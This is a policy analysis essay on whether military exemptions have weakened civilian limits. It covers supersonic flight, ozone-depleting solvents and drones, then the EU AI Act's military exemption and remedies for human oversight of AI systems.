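Aircraft flying faster than sound make a boom that people on the ground can hear. In 1964 Air Force jets made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months so that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could study how people reacted. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the later ban on civilian supersonic flight over land to public anger over tests in the 1960s and 1970s. The armed forces thus helped bring about a civilian limit by exposing the public to the booms.

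Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 to stop the government's program to build a supersonic airliner. Congress cut off the program's funding in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

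The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land never applied to military aircraft. The Air Force still uses supersonic corridors over land near its bases in California and Florida. The ban lasted more than fifty years even though civilian companies could see this exemption, and in 1978 the FAA extended the ban to flights over the ocean whose booms reached the American coast.

On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civil supersonic flight over land. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the repeal was due in December 2025, but the FAA didn't publish a proposal until July 2026. It took comments until August 17, and final noise standards are due in June 2027. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) notes that a bill to end the ban was also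 awaiting action in the Senate. The ban was still in force in November 2026. Popular Science pointed out that the FAA had proposed to lift it before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new, quieter aircraft.

The FAA's proposal would replace a speed limit with a noise limit. An aircraft could fly faster than sound if the pressure from its boom never exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times stronger. The operator would have to show the FAA that it could meet the standard and then follow any conditions the agency set.

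Pilots can do this with a technique called *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air, at about 340 meters per second near the ground but only 295 at cruising altitude. As the shock wave travels down into warmer air, it bends upward. In still air it never reaches the ground if the aircraft flies more slowly than sound travels there. With M as the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound at its own altitude, the condition is

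M × 295 < 340, so M < 1.15.

That is about a third faster than an ordinary airliner. Wind and temperature change the limit from place to place, so the crew needs accurate weather data along the route. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique on February 10, 2025, and NASA had measured it earlier.

The FAA cites the new technology, manufacturers' interest and the president's order as its reasons for repeal, but not military supersonic flight. It held eight listening sessions in August 2025, all with manufacturers and trade associations. People who live under the likely routes could comment only in writing.

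The military did help to loosen the controls on test flights. Federal agencies must normally study the environmental effects of what they approve, but they can skip the study for a *categorical exclusion*, a type of action that an agency has found normally does no significant harm. The Air Force has one for supersonic flights over land above 30,000 feet. Since 2023, the law has let an agency adopt another agency's exclusion after consulting it. NASA adopted the Air Force's in *Adoption of a Department of the Air Force Categorical Exclusion* (2024), and the FAA did the same in *Adoption of Categorical Exclusion under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), which took effect on August 24.

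In March 2026 the FAA also relied directly on a 2010 Army environmental study to clear supersonic tests over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to PRIA, a website that tracks federal rules. FAA's *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026) names the applicant as Hermeus, which develops fast uncrewed aircraft with military customers in mind.

Across the four cases, these are the clearest instances of a military judgment easing a civilian control. The Air Force was exempt from the ban when it formed its view of how supersonic flight affects people below, and the FAA then adopted that view for civilian companies. The effect is limited for now, because a company still needs special permission to fly and the FAA must check for unusual circumstances in which a flight might do serious harm. But the FAA may extend the exclusion to activities other than test flights, according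 to the notice.

### Solvents that destroyed ozone

Soldering a circuit board leaves a sticky residue that can corrode it, so manufacturers used to wash most boards afterwards. Many used CFC-113, a solvent that doesn't burn, dries quickly and hardly harms workers. It also destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut production of such chemicals. They later decided to stop nearly all of it in developed countries by the end of 1995.

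American military specifications stood in the way. MicroCare, a solvent company, says military buyers once specified every step of how a supplier made a system, including which solvents it could use, and that CFC-113 was the most popular. MicroCare has a commercial interest because it sells the replacements, but other records support the general point. As with COBOL, a company that sold to both the Army and the public found it cheaper to do everything the Army's way, in this case with a single cleaning line.

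Many of the requirements were also hard to find. A specification could require an ozone-depleting chemical without naming it, by referring to another document that did. One military specification for packing equipment referred to another specification for methyl chloroform, which also destroys ozone. The government had to compile a database that traced these references before it could remove them.

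To replace CFC-113, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Defense Department and the electronics industry's standards body tested solvents together. They first measured how clean a board was after washing with CFC-113, then checked whether boards washed with other solvents were as clean. This gave the military a reason to trust a substitute it had not chosen. A new soldering standard, MIL-STD-2000, let manufacturers pick their own solvent if the boards came out clean enough. Congress added pressure by requiring, from June 1993, a senior official's approval for any defense contract that specified one of the most damaging chemicals. The Pentagon later dropped another revision of its soldering standard because it was moving to commercial standards.

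The armed forces did keep some CFC-113. Divers and submarine crews rely on oxygen systems in which a trace of grease can start a fire, and the Navy had not found an equally good cleaner for all of the parts. A Navy standard, *MIL-STD-1330D(SH)* (September 1996), still named CFC-113 as the preferred solvent for gauges and instruments, but it restricted use to units with permission to draw on a "mission critical reserve" or on stocks at naval shipyards.

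The Navy's solvent stockpile worked much like a military exemption from the Montreal Protocol, though it was not quite one, because the Protocol limits production and trade rather than use. The stockpile did not threaten the phase-out, because civilian factories could not buy from it and nobody was making more solvent. The larger threat had been the Pentagon's purchasing rules, which forced civilian production lines to keep using the solvent. Once the Pentagon revised them, the phase-out went ahead.

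### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

By the early 2000s, Air Force crews in the United States were flying Predator drones over Afghanistan and Iraq by satellite, but civilians got no comparable freedom. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to bring drones into ordinary airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The agency's rules for small commercial drones followed in 2016. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under those rules, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight unless the FAA grants a waiver.

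Requiring pilots to keep their drones in sight limits delegation, because a pilot who can't see the drone must leave at least part of the job of spotting and avoiding other aircraft to sensors and software.

Military experience showed that long remote-controlled flights were possible, but it was poor evidence that they were safe among civilian aircraft. Air Force crews mostly flew where commanders controlled the airspace. Their accident record was also bad. In 2014 Craig Whitlock of The Washington Post counted more than 400 crashes of large American military drones since 2001.

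The FAA collected civilian evidence instead. In its BEYOND program, which began in 2020, local governments and companies flew drones under FAA supervision. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports more than 70,000 flights in the first phase, about two-thirds of them beyond the operator's sight. The FAA said data from these flights helped shape its new rule.

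The FAA proposed that rule, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025. It would let companies routinely fly drones out of sight at low altitude for deliveries, farming and inspections, without a waiver for each kind of flight. It would also let one person without a pilot's license supervise several largely automated drones.

DroneXL (2026) calls the proposal's change to right-of-way rules its most contested provision. For a century, pilots have relied on looking out and avoiding each other. Under the proposal, a drone could have priority over a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position electronically. Many old light aircraft and gliders lack the equipment to do this, so their pilots would have to avoid a small drone that they might not see.

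This dispute has slowed the rule. President Trump had ordered a final version by February 1, 2026, but the FAA reopened comments for two weeks on January 28, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the FAA sent a final text to the White House for review on July 10. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on December 3, four days before a deadline set by Congress. The old limit was therefore still in force, though it will probably not last much longer.

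The military's main influence here came through industrial policy. The president issued his drone order on June 6, 2025, the same day as his supersonic order, with the stated aim of American "drone dominance." It directed the FAA to make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine and the Pentagon to buy more American drones. A larger civilian market would give the armed forces more suppliers to choose from. So the government wanted to loosen a civilian limit partly to help the military, but it did not claim that military drones had shown the limit to be unnecessary. Delivery companies had also been asking for the same change for years, and Congress had set its own deadline before the order.

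### The four cases compared

| Civilian limit | What the military did | State of the limit in early December 2026 | Main reasons | Does it concern delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in an airliner | Flew fighters with one pilot; tested a tanker with one pilot and a safety observer in 2022 | In force; EASA postponed its decision to 2030 | Nobody could show equal safety; pilots' unions opposed the change | Yes |
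| No civil supersonic flight over land without special permission | Kept flying supersonic in its own corridors | In force, but the FAA has proposed to replace it with a noise limit | President's order, new technique, industry interest; military findings eased test flights | No |
| Phase-out of CFC-113 | Required it in specifications until the early 1990s; kept a reserve afterwards | Held | Joint tests of substitutes, revised specifications, an end to production | No |
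| Drones must stay in the operator's sight | Flew drones by satellite from the early 2000s | In force, with waivers; a replacement is under White House review | President's order, a deadline from Congress, civilian flight data, commercial demand | Yes |

None of the limits in these cases fell because civilians pointed to the military and demanded equal treatment. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the fifth claim, because agencies give the reasons that the law allows them to consider, and military practice is rarely one of them. Military practice could still have made officials more comfortable with an idea without appearing in any document.

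### Why some limits held

Four cases are too few to show how much each of the four or more possible causes contributed, but comparing the cases rules out some easy explanations.

A separate civilian regulator was not enough to protect a limit. The FAA enforces the two-pilot rule, the supersonic ban and the drone rule, and it is replacing the last two. The president, to whom the FAA's administrator answers, ordered both changes but gave no such order about airline crews. The FAA still affected how the limits changed, turning the repeal of the supersonic ban into a strict noise standard and missing both of the president's deadlines. EASA's director does not answer to any national leader, which may make it easier for the agency to tell manufacturers to wait.

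The kind of proof a regulator needs seems to matter more. An engineer can show that a supersonic flight meets the new standard by measuring pressure with microphones on the ground, but an airline that wants to show one pilot is as safe as two must prove that very rare events will stay very rare. Drones fall between these cases because a crash of a small drone usually kills nobody, so the FAA can let companies fly tens of thousands of times to find out what goes wrong. A limit therefore lasts longer when its defenders can demand proof that is expensive or slow to produce.

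Organized groups help a limit survive if they have a continuing stake in it. Airline pilots have a union, salaries to protect and their own safety at risk. Shurcliff's league won in the 1970s, but people who might someday hear a sonic boom are harder to organize than people who fly every week. In the drone case, pilots of small aircraft could not stop the rule but probably helped to delay it. Jason Ambrosi, the president of the airline pilots' union ALPA, also called in 2026 for "rigorous safety standards for all operators, including drones," according to The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country*.

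A public record of accidents helps these groups, and it can also lead legislators to seek tighter limits on the military. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington and killed 67 people, including everyone on the airliner. Investigators reported within weeks that the helicopter was not broadcasting its position through the system that most civilian aircraft must use there, and senators responded with a bill to narrow the military's exemption. If a military system makes a bad decision on a classified network, there may be no public record, and legislators will hear mainly from the people who run the system.

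Shared suppliers did the most to carry military practices into civilian work. Solvent rules reached civilian factories because the same production lines served both markets, and a military buyer could change those lines by rewriting its own specification. Boeing also sells to both markets, and its tanker has much in common with its 767 airliner. But the Air Force tested a smaller crew in the tanker's existing cockpit and didn't pay Boeing to develop the health monitors and automatic backups that EASA wants, which Boeing could have offered to airlines. If it had, the two-pilot rule would have been easier to challenge, because the equipment that regulators say is missing would exist.

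## How could an exempt military AI sector weaken civilian limits on delegation, and what would prevent it?

The European Union's AI Act limits what civilian organizations may delegate to machines but does not restrict armed forces, so it is a good place to look for ways an exemption could weaken a rule. The evidence is still thin, partly because the Act's main limit on delegation does not apply until December 2027.

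### What the Act limits and whom it exempts

That limit covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess travelers at borders or act as safety parts in medical devices. The amended law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they are doing, override them, stop them and stay aware of their own tendency to trust them too much.

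The EU AI Act does not usually require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, which picks people out by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duties start on December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive fields, such as policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

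Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion covers both armies and private contractors. Recital 24, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself, explains how the exclusion applies in borderline cases.

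The Act does not apply to software that spots people in drone video if a company makes it only for an army. If border guards borrow it for a week to decide where to send patrols, the Act applies, and the border service must ensure that the software complies. If the company sells one product to both the army and the border service, the product must comply from the start, although the army's own use remains exempt. An army can also buy the border service's version without bringing its own use under the Act.

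The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classifies drones by their purpose. The same drone is high-risk if it alerts border patrols to people it has detected, but not if it only looks for people in distress at sea so that rescuers can reach them.

Recital 24 of the AI Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that the exemption is as wide as it looks. In a 2020 case, La Quadrature du Net, the EU's highest court held that national security activities fall outside EU law only if the state carries them out without involving private companies. The AI Act exempts private companies too, so the court might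 narrow the exemption. Data protection law also still applies when, for example, an intelligence agency uses personal data that an internet provider originally collected.

### Does the civilian check come too late?

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that by the time a military system enters civilian use, regulators can't fully examine how the developers collected data, how they trained the model or what they assumed when they designed it. Suppose border guards use software trained on video that an army filmed over a war zone and then classified. The software company would struggle to show that the video represents people at a European border, and the army might forbid it to share the video at all. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX raised a similar worry about data that people never agreed to provide.

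Article 2(8) also leaves civilian research and development outside the Act until a company sells the system or puts it to use, unless the company tests it in real-world conditions. But a civilian developer knows from the start that it will have to account for its data, so it has a reason to keep records and avoid data it couldn't defend. A developer that expects only military customers may find years later that nobody recorded where its data came from.

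Gambula, the Lexify researcher, replied that military AI is far from ungoverned, because procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory." Some of these rules resemble the Act's. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) describes a Dutch law that requires the intelligence services to use accurate and complete data, trustworthy models and human involvement. American military contracts also increasingly require records.

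But most military rules address different concerns from civilian ones. A defense ministry wants to know whether the software can find a tank in fog, while a civilian assessor needs to know whether it flags some ethnic groups more often than others. Slijper added that military systems keep changing, so someone would have to repeatedly check them against the civilian requirements.

An assessor can answer many of these questions by testing the finished product. For example, they can measure error rates for different groups on new images without knowing how the developers trained the model. But testing cannot establish whether the people in the training video consented, and it may miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. Ajanovic's objection is therefore stronger about where the data came from than about how the system behaves.

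### Reuse of a military system

A police force, hospital or company might adopt a system that an army already has. Besliu describes two projects funded by the European Defence Fund that could lead to such transfers. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by Indra, is developing AI to manage cyber incidents on military networks, and a hospital could use a similar system. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes Hensoldt, is working on AI that can adapt where little data is available. In the Netherlands, Longo belongs to STEADFAST, a project that is developing drone swarms for the armed forces and first responders at the same time.

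Besliu describes no European military system that has already moved into civilian use and escaped the Act. A lawful transfer would not weaken civilian limits, because the hospital would have to meet the same standard as for any other system. Those limits would weaken only if the new user didn't realize that the Act applies, concealed the transfer or assessed the system carelessly.

Constantino and van der Linden think that a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk and need a CE marking, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU rules, but they doubt that anything guarantees compliance. According to Besliu, no EU institution tracks what happens to AI from the Defence Fund after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson said that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that." Regulators may therefore learn of a transfer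 only if the new user tells them. Requiring a civilian authority to approve each transfer would address this weakness most directly, because the new user would no longer be the only one to decide whether it had complied.

### Shared suppliers

A supplier with both military and civilian customers can transfer a technique from one market to the other without transferring a whole system. The product lines of Indra and Hensoldt show that both companies could do this. Besliu could not establish what internal controls either company has to keep data and tools from military projects out of its civilian products. Hensoldt referred questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator and the responsible EU authority.

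Palantir may matter more, because it already has large military and civilian customers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) reports that Europol (the EU's police agency), Frontex (its border agency), French intelligence and German state police forces use Palantir's Gotham platform. NATO bought a version of the company's Maven system in 2025. This is evidence that military practices could spread to civilian agencies through a shared supplier, but not that any particular practice has done so.

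The Act partly works against this route. A supplier that wants to sell one product to both civilian and military customers must make it comply. Otherwise it must build two versions, and Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, thinks a version only for security customers might not be profitable. If she is right, armies will buy software designed to civilian standards, and the civilian limits will spread to the military.

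That prediction was safer in 2024 than it is in 2026. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a report for an organization of European army commanders, puts the budget of the EU's ReArm Europe plan at more than €800 billion. Most of that money will not go to AI, but a budget of that size makes a separate military version easier to justify.

A supplier might also carry over a way of dividing work between the machine and its operator. Longo describes how such a division can become fixed within an organization that uses drone swarms. An interface puts some alerts ahead of others, or takes over tasks when the operator is busy. Managers then write procedures and train staff around it, and eventually people regard that division as the proper one. If a supplier sold a welfare office a screen built for quick targeting decisions, the product would appear to satisfy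 Article 14 because the clerk would have an override and a stop button, but in practice she might accept almost everything the system suggested.

Separate military and civilian versions would not prevent this, because the supplier could copy the military screen into the civilian version. Testing whether clerks catch errors might prevent it. An assessor could plant 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 and count how many the clerks reject. If they reject only five, they are not really overseeing the system.

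### Police and border agencies

Police and border agencies want many of the same tools as armies. The Act applies to them and treats many systems that assess or identify individual travelers as high-risk, but they have partial exemptions. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

These agencies also disclose less. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, they and their suppliers register high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU's database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. They provide fewer details there, and a separate annex exempts the suppliers from registering their instructions for use.

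An example with invented numbers shows how the waiver might harm innocent travelers. Software wrongly matches 1,000 travelers a year to a watch list, and an officer who checks a false match approves it one time in ten. With one officer checking, the border service stops 100 innocent people. A second officer judging independently would approve a tenth of those, leaving 10. The benefit is smaller if both officers make the same mistakes. If half of the first officer's errors involve faces that would fool anyone, the second officer approves those 50 and about three of the others, so the border service stops about 53.

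An agency's work falls outside the Act if it counts as national security. The EU's court distinguishes a threat to national security, which is serious and either present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk of crime and unrest, which belongs to public security. Vogiatzoglou points out that a manufacturer can't apply this distinction when it puts a system on the market, since the threat may change later. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) write in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that biometric surveillance and automated risk assessments remain largely unregulated once governments invoke national security.

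The Centre for Future Generations reports that France, supported by Italy and Sweden, led the effort to widen the AI Act's national security exemption. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Investigate Europe obtained internal documents from the negotiations and similarly found that member states had campaigned successfully to give police and border authorities more freedom to monitor people covertly. These efforts did not depend on what armies were doing with AI. But the military and national security exemptions are in the same sentence of the Act, so an agency that works with both soldiers and police can more easily present its work as exempt.

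The exemptions may also spread from one law to another. Caterina Rodelli of the campaign group Access Now told Computer Weekly (*EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space*) that the AI Act had set a dangerous precedent by creating a second, weaker standard for police and migration authorities. She said other laws were already following that precedent, such as the EU's new migration and asylum rules.

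Her example concerns the same agencies, so it supports the idea that weak rules spread among security services, but it is weak evidence that they spread to banks or warehouses. A shop that bought the border service's facial recognition software would not get the border service's waiver, so two people would still have to confirm each match.

This is nevertheless the most plausible of the routes, because the law already permits part of it. Governments could close some of the gap by publishing how often each agency relies on the waiver and how often its officers reject a match. Neither figure would reveal anything about a particular investigation.

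### Firms that want what the army is allowed

Civilian firms can also lobby to get a limit lifted. Suppose a freight firm makes 1 million dispatch decisions a year, such as which truck should take which load, and a law requires a person to make each one, at a cost of $1. Automated dispatch would cost the firm $600,000 a year instead of $1 million, so lifting the rule would be worth $400,000 a year to it.

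If an army has paid to develop automated dispatch for its convoys, and the supplier can offer a civilian version for $100,000 a year, lifting the rule becomes worth $900,000 a year, even though the rule itself has not changed.

The difference could decide whether the firm lobbies at all. If lobbying raises the chance of repeal by q, the firm expects to benefit for T years, and repeal is worth V a year, then a campaign that costs C pays when

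qTV > C.

Suppose the campaign costs $500,000 and raises the chance of repeal by 15 percentage points, and repeal would bring five years of benefits. Before the army's investment, the firm's expected gain is 0.15 × 5 × $400,000 = $300,000, which is less than the cost, so it would not campaign. After the investment, the expected gain rises to 0.15 × 5 × $900,000 = $675,000, and the firm would campaign.

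The dispatchers have the opposite interest. Whatever the machine costs, they stand to lose up to $1 million a year in wages, minus what they could earn elsewhere. Before the army invested, the firm had less than half as much at stake as the dispatchers, and afterwards it has almost as much.

The example probably exaggerates the military's importance. Commercial developers might have brought the price down to $100,000 a few years later, in which case the army only made the pressure for repeal come sooner. Repeal would also help rival freight firms that paid nothing toward the campaign, so each firm has a reason to let the others pay, though trade associations exist partly to solve that problem. Once every firm had automated, competition would force them to pass much of the saving on to customers.

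There is little direct evidence of firms asking for the freedoms the military has. The closest case involves governments. Torregrosa Basco reports that several member states raised objections late in the negotiations over the AI Act because they feared the Act would make European companies less competitive, and that the final text changed as a result. But these governments wanted to keep military AI out of the Act, which is different from wanting civilian firms to have the same freedom.

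The EU eased some civilian duties in July 2026, for other reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must still take measures to support their learning. A simplified form of quality management, previously for the very smallest companies, became available to all small and medium-sized ones. But the regulation also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

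Firms can therefore win relief without mentioning the army, so the military's example seems unnecessary as an argument. The mechanism in the freight example could still operate, though, because the freight firm would complain about the cost of the rule and have no reason to tell legislators that a military contract had more than doubled that cost.

A government could remove the new incentive by charging the firm $500,000 a year for using technology that taxpayers had paid to develop. But the fee would also discourage freight firms from using automated dispatch where it is legal and useful. Legislators could more sensibly refuse to lift a limit without results from civilian trials, such as those the FAA collected on drones, so that even good results from army convoys would count for little.

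### Effects in the opposite direction

Military secrecy reduces the amount of military technology that reaches civilians, as it did with wartime patents, but it makes the rest harder to check. A freight firm can't buy a dispatch system that the army has classified, and its lobbyist can't cite a classified success rate. However, engineers who move to civilian jobs remember what worked, and classified records are often the ones a civilian assessor most needs.

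Military interest in AI may also lead governments to tighten civilian rules. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so a government that worries about its rivals has a reason to control both. They mention bans on publishing research and restrictions on researchers' travel. Governments already control exports of AI hardware, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect similar controls on software and algorithms. They think officials who are unsure how much AI matters in war will restrict too much out of caution.

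These controls would mostly determine who can obtain a technology, so a bank that lawfully has a model could still let it refuse loans. They would offset the pull toward automation only by making good models scarcer or more expensive. If export controls kept the freight firm's supplier from using the best model, the firm would save less, but the law on dispatch decisions would be no stricter.

Public alarm about military AI could strengthen civilian limits on delegation. On February 28, 2026, American forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. The Centre for Future Generations notes that investigations pointed to human failure rather than AI, but more than 120 members of Congress still demanded to know what part AI had played in choosing targets. Their questions were about the military, but legislators who distrust AI decisions in war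 may also be harder to persuade when freight lobbyists seek looser limits on civilian automation.

### How well would the remedies work?

*Separate versions* of a product are easy to require but would achieve the least. They keep features allowed only for military use, such as never refusing a request, out of the civilian product, but they don't stop engineers from reusing what they know or suppliers from lobbying. They may even protect civilian limits less well than a single version, since a supplier selling one product in both markets must make all of it comply with those limits. Requiring every supplier to build two versions would also favor the large defense companies that can afford it.

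*Checks during development* would address Ajanovic's objection most directly. Torregrosa Basco proposes an EU framework that would cover military and dual-use AI from research to use. Because defense is the member states' responsibility, she thinks this would probably require changing the EU's treaties. But the EU has power over research and the internal market, so it could probably regulate the earlier stages. It could also attach conditions to its own defense funding.

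Funding conditions look like the most practical safeguard. The Defence Fund could require each project to keep a sealed record of where its data came from, what the developers tested and which faults they found. An assessor with a security clearance would open it only if someone proposed a civilian use. At a guess of 2 percent of project costs, this would add about €630,000 to EU-GUARDIAN and FaRADAI combined.

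The condition would not reach projects that national governments pay for, or American suppliers that take no money from the fund. The Centre for Future Generations also thinks the EU is unlikely to extend the Act to defense while it is trying to simplify its rules. The European Defence Agency is working on a way to certify military AI, but that work is not binding. Ajanovic wants binding prohibitions and human rights protections for military systems themselves, which goes even further beyond what governments have been willing to accept.

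*Civilian approval on transfer* fits reuse best and would add a safeguard. For most sensitive uses other than biometrics, the Act lets providers assess their own systems, so a military system could enter civilian use without an outside examination. An authority that had to approve the transfer could refuse a system with no records or require the supplier to retrain it. In an emergency, such as a flood, it could allow temporary use and examine the system afterwards. Approval would work better if designers had planned for it. Longo argues that they need to deliberately build limits into a system's architecture from the start. The software might, for example, log every use and refuse to share data with unapproved uses.

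It is hard to decide what counts as a transfer. A police force that borrows an army's drone software has plainly received a military system, but a company that reuses a fifth of a military project's code in a hospital product may sincerely believe it has built something new.

*Public registers* are the easiest remedy to adopt, because the EU already has one. Providers must register high-risk systems in most of the sensitive fields, as well as systems in those fields that they have judged not to be high-risk. The July 2026 regulation shortened the filing for the second group but kept the duty to register, on the grounds that it is crucial for public accountability. An additional entry could state whether the system, or any major part of it, began in a military project. An assessor would then know where to look, and the entry would not disclose how the military system works. But entries for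 police and border systems would go into the closed section of the database, and the public would learn about them only if the Commission published totals.
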